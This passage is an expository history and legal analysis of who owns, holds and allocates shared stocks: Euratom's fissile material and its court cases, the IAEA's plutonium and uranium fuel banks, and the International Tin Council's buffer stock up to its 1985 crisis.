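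The utility then loads the fuel, which is the Community's property, into its reactor and gradually uses it up. The reactor also produces plutonium, which belongs to the Community from the start but stays with the utility. The Agency has more influence over the plutonium, because it must authorise storage and any export must go through it.

| Stage | Title | Custody | Decides on use | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
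| Contract, before delivery | Supplier | Supplier | Utility chooses supplier and quantity | Agency, by refusing to sign; Commission, by vetoing the Agency's decision |
| Fuel in store or reactor | Community | Utility | Utility | Commission, if the utility breaks safeguards rules |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | Community | Utility | Utility, within its own needs | Agency over storage; Commission over exports |

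The Commission's strongest power over fuel already in use comes from safeguards, which let it withdraw material from a company that breaks the rules. It can also withdraw natural uranium, which the Community does not own, so this power doesn't depend on title.

### France and the deadlocked Council

The supply chapter had a seven-year trial period. Article 76 then required the Council, made up of the member governments, either to confirm the chapter or to adopt new rules unanimously on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission proposed amendments in November 1964, a month before the period ended, but the Council neither confirmed the old rules nor agreed on new ones. France concluded that the chapter had lapsed and from 1965 stopped applying it.

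France's state-owned Atomic Energy Commission then traded without the Agency. It imported 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from Kahl in West Germany, 116 kg of plutonium from Italy's electricity company and more plutonium from Canada, and supplied about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to Italy. Some of this was civil material that the Community already owned, yet the Community discovered the deals mainly through inquiries in 1968.

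In *Case 7/71* (1971), the European Court of Justice ruled against France on the trades and on its failure to notify a contract to process South African uranium. It dismissed a further complaint about missing annual reports. The Court held that powers states had transferred to the Community, in this case the Agency's exclusive right over contracts, could return to them only under an express provision of the treaty.

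The ruling also settled what happens if the Council fails to decide, which Article 76 had left out. France took such a failure to mean that the old rules expired, but the Court held that they continued until the Council replaced them. The Commission had asked the Council to change the rules, but the governments could not agree. The Court described the old rules as temporary, yet they are still in the treaty more than fifty years later.

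France had a better argument about what the Agency did in practice. The treaty's drafters had expected uranium to be scarce, but by the 1960s there was a surplus. For enriched uranium, the Community depended on the United States Atomic Energy Commission, which according to France required the name of the user and the intended use for each purchase. The United States therefore held much of the real authority to allocate it. The Court accepted that the Agency had not been able to balance supply and demand to produce a market price. But it found that the Agency's part in the agreement with the United States had given users in different member states equal access, and that market conditions could not make a binding rule optional.

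### Who guards the material

In Ruling 1/78, *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1978), the European Court of Justice dealt with custody. Governments were negotiating a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, and the Court held that the member states could not join it without the Community. Its reasons included the Community's ownership of special fissile material.

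This is probably the greatest effect that title has had in court. The Labour MP David Stoddart told Parliament there was "considerable concern" about the ruling's implications for the ownership and control of British nuclear supplies (Hansard, *Euratom Treaty*). Two months after the judgment, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, gave Parliament a narrower account of it, saying that the government had a clear responsibility to protect nuclear material in the United Kingdom and that the Community would have to be associated with the states in accepting the convention (Hansard, 1979).

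The Community did become a party, as the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 2007* (2007) records. Its legal title helped it join an international agreement alongside its members, but the guards still answered to national authorities and the operators.

### Portuguese uranium and Russian uranium

Two disputes in the late 1980s and 1990s each tested one of the Agency's two powers. The first concerned the right of option. Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU), a Portuguese mining company, had to export everything it produced because Portugal had no power reactors. France's state electricity company had bought about 73 per cent of ENU's output under a long-term contract but would not sign another. Open-market prices did not cover ENU's costs, so in 1987 ENU asked the Agency to use its right of option to buy 350 tonnes of uranium concentrate.

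The Agency promised to consider the matter and tried to interest other utilities, but none wanted the uranium. In December 1990 ENU formally referred the case to the Commission, which sent only an interim reply. In *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the European Court of Justice treated the Agency's years of inaction as an implied refusal to use its option. It found that the Commission had broken the treaty by not deciding on that refusal within a month.

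The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 July 1993* (1993) rejected ENU's requests, on the grounds that its prices were uncompetitive and that neither the treaty nor the Agency's rules established a "Community preference". Users could negotiate with producers of their choice, inside or outside the Community. The Agency could do no more for ENU than keep encouraging utilities to buy. The Agency needed nobody's consent to exercise its option but chose not to, so it was not paralysed in the strict sense.

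The other dispute was about refusing a contract. In November 1993 Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), which ran a German nuclear power station, submitted a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL). The price was low and the contract did not state the uranium's origin. When the Agency asked, BNFL replied that the uranium would come from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and probably from Russia.

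The Agency was trying to limit deliveries from these countries to about 20 to 25 per cent of the Community's supplies. On 6 January 1994 it signed KLE's contract on condition that none of the uranium came from those countries, directly or indirectly. KLE then had a valid contract, but for uranium that its supplier had not planned to deliver, so the condition had much the same effect as a refusal.

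KLE argued that the Agency had to sign any contract that met the formal requirements, had no authority to limit imports and was forcing KLE to pay too much. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) rejected all three arguments. The Commission reasoned that if KLE alone could buy so much cheap uranium, it would gain the privileged position over other users that Article 52 forbids. That was a legal obstacle, so the Agency's duty to meet every order did not apply. The Commission also cited the need to diversify supplies and a 1990 agreement with the Soviet Union that required trade at market-related prices.

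No utility had a fixed quota. The Commission defended the range of 20 to 25 per cent on the ground that it let the Agency take account of individual circumstances, while KLE complained that the Agency had never published its limits. Both points are fair, because a flexible limit is easier to adapt to a particular buyer but makes it harder for the buyer to predict a refusal or to show that the Agency has treated it worse than a competitor.

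ENU and KLE both kept litigating and lost, in final judgments that the Euratom Supply Agency dates to 1997 and 1999 respectively. By then the Agency maintained that it would not make utilities buy European uranium but could stop them from buying Russian uranium. This power is closer to a veto over buyers than to allocation authority, although limiting one source does affect how much the others can sell.

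### A Brazilian stock in Germany

The Community's title also has geographical gaps. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) had Urenco, a European company, enrich uranium and paid Siemens to store it in Germany. In 1993 INB arranged to supply some of this stock to American power stations through Nuexco, a trading company. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the buyer would become the owner, return a similar quantity later and pay INB for using it in the meantime. Nuexco had already made a separate deal with the Swiss bank UBS, and after Nuexco's group went bankrupt, INB and UBS fought over the uranium.

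INB argued that nobody had asked the Commission for permission to export the uranium, so it had legally remained under European control and ownership. The Community's title would then have protected the uranium from the bank. The European Court of Justice rejected the argument in September 2006. Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) reports that the court interpreted "processing" in Article 75 to include enrichment. That article exempts from the supply chapter any material that a foreign customer sends for processing and then takes back or sends elsewhere outside the Community. Common ownership doesn't apply to such material either.

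Enriched uranium could therefore be stored in Germany for years without belonging to the Community. The Commission had wanted all enrichment contracts to pass through the Agency, but Agence Europe (2006) reported that contracts between foreign producers and European enrichment companies needed only notification. The Agency would know about the uranium but could not refuse the contracts.

### What Britain took with it

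The United Kingdom joined Euratom in 1973 and left both it and the European Union on 31 January 2020, although the treaty's rules continued to apply there until the end of that year. Under the withdrawal agreement, the Community then lost its title to special fissile material in Britain, and ownership passed to whoever already had the right to use and consume it.

For a British power company, this changed little in practice. It kept the same fuel in the same store, with the same right to use it, and it had borne the gains and losses all along. The government had far more work replacing Euratom's safeguards with a national system and negotiating new nuclear agreements with supplier countries such as the United States and Canada.

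The agreement treated material in Britain differently if a company in the remaining member states had the right to use it. The company became the owner, but the Commission kept the right to make the company deposit the material in a supervised store and the right to conclude contracts for supplying the material to buyers outside the Community. It also kept the other rights that had come with the Community's title. The negotiators preserved the powers they cared about by listing them. This suggests that Euratom's ownership had been mainly a convenient legal basis for powers that a treaty could also grant without it.

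### Refusal or ownership

The Agency's power to refuse contracts has probably affected more purchases than common ownership has. KLE's case is the clearest evidence because it concerned natural uranium, which the Community would not have owned even after delivery. The Agency could still keep Russian uranium out of the contract for the 400 tonnes. Its refusal was effective because it has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In the French case, the Commission told the Court that contracts bypassing the Agency were void, and a utility planning years of fuel deliveries needs a contract it can enforce.

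This argument has limits. Court cases overrepresent refusals, since a company that accepts common ownership has no reason to sue. France bypassed the Agency for years before losing in court, which suggests that refusal works better against a commercial utility than against a government whose own atomic agency does the buying.

The power has since come back into use as an instrument of policy because of Russian supplies. In May 2025 the Commission published a plan to end the European Union's dependence on Russian energy. It announced trade measures on enriched uranium and restrictions on new contracts, which the Agency would have to co-sign, for Russian uranium and other nuclear materials. The first bill to follow, in June 2025, covered gas and oil and left the nuclear measures for separate proposals.

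Using the Agency has a political advantage over sanctions, which need the agreement of every member state. Hungary, which has a Russian-built nuclear power station, repeatedly opposed sanctions on the nuclear sector after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Commission can issue directives to the Agency without a unanimous vote. But refusing new contracts leaves existing ones in force, so a utility that signed a long-term contract early could keep receiving Russian fuel for years.

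A complete ban would also go well beyond the limits of the 1990s, when the Agency accepted up to a quarter of supplies from the former Soviet republics and based its case against KLE partly on the low price. A ban on Russian material at any price would need a different legal obstacle, such as a new regulation or a finding that the purchases endangered security of supply. Utilities with Soviet-designed reactors, which have few other suppliers of suitable fuel, might invoke Article 66 and ask to contract directly. The Commission would then have to decide whether its own restrictions had left them without fuel at a reasonable price.

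## The International Atomic Energy Agency as keeper of nuclear material, 1956 to 2026

Seventy states signed the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 26 October 1956, while six European governments were negotiating Euratom. The IAEA is best known for its inspectors, but the Statute also allows it to receive nuclear material, store it and decide who uses it. It kept no fuel reserve for its first sixty years. Since 2019 it has owned a stock of enriched uranium in a warehouse at a metal plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan.

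President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the United Nations in December 1953. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, its chief purpose was to reduce American and Soviet stocks of fissile material until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. Eisenhower asked for much less than Baruch had in 1946, because governments would choose what to hand over.

### The bank in the Statute

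Under Article IX of the IAEA Statute, members may offer as much special fissile material as they think advisable. The donor may store the material itself or, if the IAEA agrees, move it to an IAEA depot. Either way, the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, decides how to use it. A donor can't insist that the IAEA keep its contribution separate or send it to a particular project. If the IAEA tells a donor to deliver some of the material to another member, the donor must do so without delay.

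The Board now has 35 members with one vote each, and it decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. Allocating a donor's uranium takes 18 votes if every member votes, but only 13 if just the quorum of 24 is present and voting. No member, including the donor, has a veto over the Board.

The Statute doesn't settle who owns the material. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) point out in *Atoms for Peace* that a member might either sell or lease it to the IAEA. Both men had worked for the American side in the negotiations, and they approved of the omission. They thought the legal form hardly mattered as long as the recipient accepted safeguards.

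The drafters gave more thought to the depots. The Statute requires the IAEA to protect its stores against sabotage and "forcible seizure", and includes guards among the agency's staff. Bechhoefer and Stein doubted that Vienna, the planned headquarters, was suitable for storing fissile material. They suggested an island, where staff could dump the stock into the sea in an emergency.

On paper, the Board had strong power over donated material, but donors decided whether to give, how much and on what terms. The rules also favoured donors by making a first contribution available for only one calendar year unless the Board decided otherwise. A reactor needs fuel for decades, so a state that built one relying on an IAEA allocation would have taken a considerable risk.

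### India's objection

The draft that twelve governments brought to the 1956 conference also gave the IAEA power over material that a state had produced itself. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the spent fuel. For projects under its safeguards, the IAEA would have had almost unlimited control over what happened to this plutonium. The United States wanted the IAEA to have this power because plutonium then had few peaceful uses, and American officials feared that idle stocks would build up in many countries.

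India led the opposition. Its delegates argued that the Board could "dictate in perpetuity" how much fissile material each state received, and could use that power for political or economic reasons unrelated to security. India, Ceylon, Egypt and Indonesia proposed letting states keep their plutonium under safeguards for later peaceful use. Bechhoefer and Stein report that safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates, and that the compromise on plutonium removed the last obstacle to a unanimous vote.

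The compromise is in Article XII.A.5. A state may keep the plutonium it needs for research or for reactors "existing or under construction", and the state specifies the reactors. The IAEA can require the state to deposit any excess, but must return it promptly if the state asks to use it under the same conditions.

Suppose a country separates 300 kg of plutonium. Its laboratories need 20 kg, a working reactor can take 80 kg and a reactor under construction will take 120 kg. The country keeps 220 kg and deposits the other 80 kg. If it starts building another reactor that needs 80 kg, it can have the deposit back. The clause doesn't specify how many years of fuel count as need. If the working reactor uses 80 kg a year and the country may count three years' supply, it has no excess to deposit.

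A state that deposits plutonium with the IAEA gives up custody but keeps title and still decides how the material is used. The IAEA can insist on receiving the plutonium, but it has little authority to refuse a request to return it.

American fears about stockpiles had some basis. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and *The Other Fissile Material* (2018), a report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates that India has about 6 tonnes of plutonium from power reactors outside safeguards, which it could use for civil or military purposes. But even the stricter draft wouldn't have covered the plutonium in the 1974 test, because it came from a reactor Canada had supplied directly. The Statute gave the IAEA these rights only over its own projects and arrangements whose parties asked for its safeguards.

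### Why governments went round the IAEA

The IAEA never had the exclusive right to supply nuclear material. In 1954 Vyshinsky, who had led the Soviet attack on world ownership six years earlier, asked whether transfers between states would need the new agency's approval. The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, replied that the agency would control only the material set aside for its own projects. Any state could supply another without the agency's approval.

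By early 1957 the United States had negotiated 41 nuclear agreements with 39 countries, according to Bechhoefer and Stein. These agreements generally promised fuel for at least five years. The Soviet Union offered lighter conditions, asking only for a promise of peaceful use. A government that wanted a research reactor could therefore get one sooner from the United States, or with fewer inspections from the Soviet Union.

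The United States promised the IAEA 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and said it would match other members' contributions until July 1960. The 5,000 kg was about seventy times the combined amount of fissile material that Britain (20 kg) and the Soviet Union (50 kg) had offered. But it came out of 20,000 kg that the United States had set aside for friendly countries, which left three quarters for direct deals.

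A government that supplies a reactor directly to another country chooses the recipient and earns its goodwill. If it gives uranium to the IAEA instead, the Board chooses the recipient. The ban on earmarking material protected recipients from political favouritism, but it probably also removed much of a donor's reason for using the IAEA. Before the agency opened, Bechhoefer and Stein warned that nearly all feasible projects might go ahead without it unless governments coordinated their programmes with its own. Fischer later reached a similar judgement, writing that by 1957 none of Eisenhower's four main tasks for the agency seemed likely to be carried out soon.

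The Board needed only a majority vote to allocate fuel, but it was short of uranium. To prevent the shortage, the Statute would have had to oblige members to contribute uranium or forbid them to trade it directly, and the governments with uranium to offer had shown no wish for either.

### The plutonium storage talks

Custody came up again in the 1970s, when several countries planned to separate plutonium on a large scale. They expected uranium to become scarce and hoped to run a new generation of reactors on recycled plutonium. India's test had shown that a government could also use plutonium in a nuclear explosive. *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage* (Kupp, 1983) emphasises that separated plutonium is also an easy target for theft. Article XII.A.5 provided a legal basis for taking the excess into international stores.

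Some people wanted to go further. *International consensus sought on plutonium storage* describes a proposal by Russell Fox and Mason Willrich for international custody of plutonium as the first step towards a wider regime for sensitive nuclear work. An article in the IAEA's bulletin called for a system that would treat all states alike and regulate the release of plutonium "both for export and for domestic use". A government would then need clearance to use its own plutonium in its own reactors.

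The IAEA's Director General convened an expert group in December 1978, with members from most of the countries that had advanced nuclear programmes. For three years it worked on a single scheme for international plutonium storage. *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983) recounts that a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive scheme in early 1982, and three other countries responded with one more restrictive than the original. The group sent all three schemes to the Board without recommending any of them. *International Plutonium Storage* (Turrentine, 1983) says that some participants "broke ranks". Turrentine, who worked for the American arms control agency, was already asking how to continue pursuing the idea.

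Suppose an owner has 2 tonnes of plutonium in an international store and asks for 500 kg. Under the loosest release rule, the owner declares a peaceful use, accepts safeguards and collects the plutonium. The staff can check the paperwork and record where the material is going, but they can't refuse the request.

A stricter rule would require the owner to name a reactor and show that a fuel factory is ready to receive the plutonium. The IAEA could reject a request only if it was incomplete. Under the strictest rule, the IAEA would judge how much the reactor needed. It might release 300 kg and hold back 200 kg because it considered the owner's construction schedule unrealistic. The IAEA would then have allocation authority over the plutonium, although the owner would still have title.

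The owners had paid to separate the plutonium because they wanted fuel that no foreign government could cut off. If the IAEA could refuse to release it, they would have spent a great deal of money to become dependent on another foreign body whose Board included their rivals and suppliers. India had made essentially this argument in 1956, and consented only in exchange for a promise of prompt return. In 1982, after three years of work on a common scheme, the developing countries proposed a looser one, which suggests that they still required that promise.

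But a store that returns plutonium on request does little to stop a government that has decided to build a bomb. It does provide a warning, since the IAEA would know when the material left and could check whether it reached the reactor. The strictest scheme was evidently meant to do more than warn. Making release more automatic made the store more acceptable to owners but less useful to everyone else.

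The location of the stores was another limit. In a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, *Plutonium storage*), the energy minister John Moore described the proposals as an extension of existing safeguards and said Britain expected to store only plutonium from its own reprocessing plants. If other countries took the same view, most of the international stores would have been at existing national plants, guarded by the host state's police.

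With no scheme in place, stocks continued to grow. *The Other Fissile Material* counts about 333 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2016 that was civil or that the United States had declared surplus to its weapons programme. Japan owned 47 tonnes, of which 37 were in other countries. Owners will evidently accept foreign custody when it comes with a reprocessing contract, so in the talks they probably objected to the conditions of release rather than to custody itself. Britain held 110 tonnes of its own plutonium and had no fuel plant and few reactors that could use it. Nearly all of Britain's stock would have counted as excess under the test in Article XII.A.5.

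The idea still has supporters. A working group of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, has proposed placing excess plutonium in IAEA custody. Anyone pursuing this would have to settle whose forecast of future need determines what is "excess", the question that divided the expert group.

### The fuel bank at Ulba

Low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors, was easier to bring under international ownership. It can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and a government asking for it is a buyer rather than an owner trying to recover its property. The concern was that countries afraid of losing their supply would build enrichment plants, which can also make weapons material. In 2005 an expert group suggested in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches* that the IAEA might guarantee supplies, for example by administering a fuel bank.

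The first money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In 2006 it offered $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, if governments would add $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan did so. The Statute would have let the Board borrow the money without making members liable for the debt, but the IAEA didn't need to borrow because of these gifts.

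The gifts also avoided two of the Statute's constraints. Donors of uranium can't choose how the IAEA uses it, but these donors gave money for one named purpose. The bank took nothing from the regular budget, which needs a two-thirds majority, so governments that disliked the plan couldn't block it by refusing to pay.

Many developing countries disliked early proposals for fuel banks because buyers would have had to give up enrichment, as Arms Control Today's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015) explains. The IAEA dropped that condition, which made the bank more acceptable but also allows a government to buy from the bank and still build an enrichment plant.

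The Board authorised the bank in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in two deliveries in late 2019. *IAEA Board Approves Agreement for Hosting the IAEA’s LEU Fuel Bank*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative press release, calls the bank the first international fuel bank outside any single country's control. That description is accurate for title but less accurate for custody.

The host agreement in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) recognises the IAEA as the legal owner of the uranium, which fills up to 60 steel cylinders. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it, whether by court order, government decree or new legislation. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan pays for the electricity, heating and local staff.

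The cylinders stand in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, whose workers move, weigh and maintain them. The IAEA can fit locks, seals and monitoring equipment and has the right to enter at any time, although Kazakhstan may send an escort. Officials dealing with an emergency and Kazakh safety inspectors can enter without the Director General's consent. Kazakh police and guards protect the site, whereas the drafters of 1956 had imagined that the IAEA would employ its own guards.

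Custody is therefore shared in law, but Kazakhstan has the stronger physical position. If it broke the agreement, the IAEA could demand arbitration. Each side would choose an arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. If Kazakhstan delayed its choice and the two arbitrators then disagreed on the third, a year could pass before the tribunal was complete.

The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice. Notice to end it after the first term was therefore due by January 2026. Without such notice, it continues to 2037.

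### A request from a cut-off utility

The Board set the conditions for a sale in advance. The buyer's supply must have failed, and the buyer must be unable to obtain uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, said in remarks published by the IAEA that the bank was for an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption", so a high price or an unpaid bill doesn't qualify. The buyer must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, covering all its peaceful nuclear work, and be complying with it. The Board must not be considering any unresolved safeguards question about the buyer.

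The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and can sign the supply contract without a new Board vote. This protects a buyer with enemies on the Board, because they would need to win a majority to intervene, whereas in a vote on the contract they would only need to deny the buyer a majority. But the Director General works under the Board's control, and members who can keep a safeguards dispute on the Board's agenda may be able to make the buyer ineligible.

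In a hypothetical case, a country has one large power reactor, and the government of its usual supplier bans exports to it over a border dispute. The utility needs 30 tonnes of enriched uranium. The IAEA describes its full stock of 90 tonnes as enough to run a 1,000-megawatt reactor, apparently for about three years. The request would take roughly a third of that stock, and it could fail at eight points.

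| Step | Who could stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The utility's own government | By not applying, since the bank sells to member states |
| Proof of need | Director General | By finding that another seller could supply the fuel |
| Safeguards check | Director General, or indirectly the Board | By finding a breach, or because a dispute is still open |
| Contract | The buyer or the IAEA | By failing to agree on payment or conditions of use |
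| Preparation at Ulba | Plant operator or Kazakh safety authorities | By stopping work or suspending the licence |
| Export | Kazakhstan | By holding up the shipment, in breach of the agreement |
| Transit | Russia, or another state on the route | By refusing passage |
| Fuel fabrication | The manufacturer or its government | By refusing to make the fuel rods |

If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of success, the fuel would arrive only about two times in three, though friendly governments would improve those odds.

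Kazakhstan has promised not to obstruct the movement of the uranium, except under its safety rules and a notice procedure. The IAEA must list what it will export at least 90 days ahead and give the route at least 30 days ahead. So the utility can't expect delivery in less than three months, which should be manageable because power stations refuel on a long schedule. The IAEA also needs the government's consent to sell its imported property inside Kazakhstan, so a contract that passed title to the buyer at the warehouse might need Kazakh approval.

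Kazakhstan is landlocked, so shipments to most buyers must cross a neighbour's territory. In June 2015 the IAEA signed an agreement with Russia to let the uranium and equipment cross Russian territory in both directions, and it later made a transit agreement with China. If the usual supplier in the example is Russia, the government that cut off the utility would also control the main route for the replacement. Title gives the IAEA a clear right to demand its uranium back if a shipment is stopped in Russia, but not the means to move it.

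The bank holds uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must convert and make into fuel rods for a particular type of reactor. Receiving 30 tonnes from Ulba won't keep the reactor running if the supplier that cut the utility off is also the only company that makes the right rods.

### The reserve at Angarsk

Russia set up its own reserve in 2010 at the International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk, Siberia, under an agreement with the IAEA. The reserve holds about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which Russia stores and pays to maintain. Russia has agreed to supply the uranium and grant the export licences when the IAEA's Director General requests a delivery to an eligible state. Russia keeps title until delivery, when it passes to the IAEA and then immediately to the buyer.

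The IAEA therefore has a right to call on the reserve but does not own it. If Russia refused, the IAEA could complain that Russia had broken a promise. At Ulba it could also claim the uranium as its own. That is a stronger legal position, but for some time it might make no practical difference to a utility that has run out of fuel.

If someone other than Russia cut off the supply, Angarsk could well be the better source. Russia has the railways, the ports and a large fuel industry, so one willing government could clear several of the steps in the table. If Russia cut off the supply, the Angarsk reserve would be nearly useless, but the uranium at Ulba might still be shipped out through China.

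Neither reserve appears to have supplied a reactor. The IAEA's secretariat described its bank as "designed to be used rarely", and the commercial market has usually offered alternatives, so a lack of requests isn't evidence that the reserves can't operate. But without requests, nobody has tested Kazakhstan's promise to let the uranium leave the country, Russia's promise to allow its transit, or the Director General's freedom to approve an unpopular buyer. It is harder still to establish whether the reserves have discouraged any country from building an enrichment plant.

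### Iran's uranium

Iran has already sent enriched uranium abroad once, under the 2015 nuclear agreement, when it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. Russia took title as well as custody, and Iran kept no claim on the material, so the two sides didn't need a rule for its release.

By the IAEA's estimate, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. That month Russia offered to take Iran's excess material and turn it into reactor fuel. The public offer covered custody and processing but not who would own the fuel or whether Iran could ask for any of the uranium back.

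The Statute's rule for plutonium would be a poor model here. Iran might accept a deposit that the IAEA had to return promptly for a declared peaceful use, but the United States would hardly agree if the uranium could come back still enriched to 60 per cent. Russia could dilute the material first and return it as low-enriched fuel, which would make nearly automatic release much less dangerous. Another exchange like the one in 2015 would end Iran's claim, but Iran would have nothing to reclaim if the other side broke the agreement.

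## The International Tin Council, 1956 to 1990: a body that owned its stock and could borrow

Like the IAEA at Ulba, the International Tin Council owned its stock, but it also bought and sold tin for almost thirty years. It administered six International Tin Agreements between 1956 and 1989, through which producing and consuming countries tried to steady the price of tin. The Council also borrowed against its stock, and in October 1985 it defaulted with gross liabilities of about £900 million.

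The price of tin is naturally unstable because mines and factories are slow to respond to it, so a small surplus can cause a large fall. Witzig, in *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, found that production and consumption were within 5 per cent of each other in only a third of the years from 1910 to 1978.

### Floor, ceiling and stock

The Council set a floor price and a ceiling price. A manager ran its *buffer stock*, a store of tin and cash, buying tin when the price was low and selling it when the price was high. Under the United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1981), the ceiling was 30 per cent above the floor. When the price was at or below the floor, the manager had to offer to buy for as long as he had money, unless the Council told him otherwise. When it was at or above the ceiling, he had to sell until he ran out of tin. Between the two prices, he could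 trade to slow a fall near the floor or a rise near the ceiling, but he needed the Council's permission to trade in the middle third of the range.

The Council could also limit its producing members' exports once its stock held most of the tin it was permitted to hold. This gave it some allocation authority over how much each producer could sell, though not over who received the tin.

Producers and consumers each had 1,000 votes as a group, divided among members mainly by how much tin they produced or consumed. Most decisions needed a majority in both groups, and some needed two thirds in both.

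According to *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990), the Council kept the price within its range about 70 per cent of the time in its first 23 years. Some economists gave more of the credit to sales from the American strategic stockpile than to the Council. The stockpile held 350,000 tonnes in 1955, about two years' world consumption, while the Council's first stock was only 25,000 tonnes, counting cash and metal together.

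### Defending a floor of £7,000

Suppose the floor is £7,000 a tonne and the ceiling £9,100. The manager has £70 million in cash and 5,000 tonnes of tin. Demand falls, and at the floor price mines offer 4,000 tonnes more than industry wants. The manager buys the surplus for £28 million, which leaves him with £42 million and 9,000 tonnes. If demand recovers and the price reaches the ceiling, he can sell the 4,000 tonnes for £36.4 million, a profit of £8.4 million before storage costs.

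If the surplus continues, the buffer stock manager can buy another 6,000 tonnes before his cash runs out and the price falls. The members then lose part of what they paid in, but the Council owes nothing. In 1958 the Council's actual buffer stock ran out of money during an effort to hold the floor price. The Council survived because it had no bank debt and still owned its tin.

From 1965 the agreements let the Council borrow on the security of its tin. Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, reports that banks would lend 70 to 75 per cent of the tin's value, so the manager could pledge tin, buy more with the loan and pledge that too, as in the earlier fuel example. At 70 per cent, he could eventually hold nearly 50,000 tonnes.

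| Stage | Cash | Tin | Debt | Cash and tin, less debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before buying | £70m | 5,000 t | None | £105m |
| After buying 4,000 tonnes | £42m | 9,000 t | None | £105m |
| All cash spent | None | 15,000 t | None | £105m |
| All tin pledged, repeatedly | None | 50,000 t | £245m | £105m |
| Price falls to £4,000, without borrowing | None | 15,000 t | None | £60m |
| Price falls to £4,000, with borrowing | None | 50,000 t | £245m | −£45m |

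Borrowing lets the manager take another 35,000 tonnes off the market, so he can defend the floor for much longer. But when the price falls to £4,000, the members lose all of the £105 million they paid in, instead of the £45 million they would have lost without borrowing, and the lenders lose £45 million.

### Fewer members and more tin

The Sixth Agreement came into force in July 1982, during the worst recession for fifty years. The Council lost its largest consumer, the United States, which had first joined in 1976 but objected to the agreement's drift towards a producers' cartel. It also lost one of its largest producers, Bolivia, which had very high mining costs and had wanted higher floor prices.

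The new agreement provided for a stock of 30,000 tonnes paid for by governments and another 20,000 paid for by borrowing. Because there were fewer members, governments paid for only 20,000 tonnes. In 1982 alone, the manager bought more than 51,000 tonnes.

The Council restricted exports from April 1982, and its members cut theirs by almost 40 per cent for three years. Other sellers took their place, benefiting from a price that the members were paying to support. Brazil, which had never joined, raised its exports by more than half in 1984, to over a tenth of the world total, and smugglers in Southeast Asia sold a similar amount. The members' share of world production fell from 74 per cent in 1980 to 52 per cent in 1984.

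Exchange rates made the floor more expensive to defend. *The Collapse of Tin* (McFadden, 1986) notes that the floor stayed at 29.15 Malaysian ringgit a kilogram from 1982 until the collapse. But the ringgit followed the American dollar, while the Council did most of its borrowing and trading in pounds. The floor was about £7,000 a tonne when the pound bought 4.2 ringgit, and about £10,000 when it bought 2.9. The dollar's rise therefore increased the floor in sterling by more than 40 per cent during a glut, although the Council had not voted for any increase.

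### Tin that belonged to somebody else

The manager also dealt in forward contracts on the London Metal Exchange, which are agreements to buy or sell tin at a later date, usually in three months. Forward purchases let him support the price without paying in full immediately. A higher price also raised the value of the tin he had already pledged, which made the Council's finances look healthier and allowed it to buy more. Mallory compares the result to a pyramid scheme that would probably collapse unless the members put in more money.

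Rogers gives the legal limit on the stock as 62,823 tonnes. The manager got round it with "special borrows", in which a dealer bought tin for cash and sold it forward to the Council, which paid interest and commission. The dealer owned the tin in the meantime, so it didn't appear in the Council's official holdings even though the Council had arranged to keep it off the market. When trading stopped, the Council had 52,540 tonnes in its own name and controlled another 26,845 in the names of banks and brokers. The total was about a quarter over the limit, although the tin the Council owned was within it.

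### Why the floor did not come down

By early 1985 the Council could stop defending the floor, lower it, ask its members for money or tighten export controls. Canada wanted a lower floor, but Malaysia, the largest producer among the members, refused. Mallory states that Malaysia could block a change alone because significant changes needed two thirds of the votes in each group.

The text published by the United Nations suggests that Malaysia could not block a lower floor price alone. Some decisions required a two-thirds majority, but changing the floor price required only a simple majority in each group. No member could have more than 450 of its group's 1,000 votes. Malaysia had 363 in Witzig's table for 1979 and, on the same production figures, would have had about 449 once Bolivia left. It could then have blocked a lower floor price with the support of Indonesia, Thailand or Australia.

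If the Council could not agree on a new floor price, the old one stayed in force and the manager kept buying tin, which made a deadlock expensive. The Executive Chairman, who headed the staff, could suspend the manager's trading between sessions, but he then had to call a meeting within 14 days, and trading resumed if the meeting reached no decision. In March 1985 the members compromised by letting the manager trade below the floor without lowering it.

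### 24 October 1985

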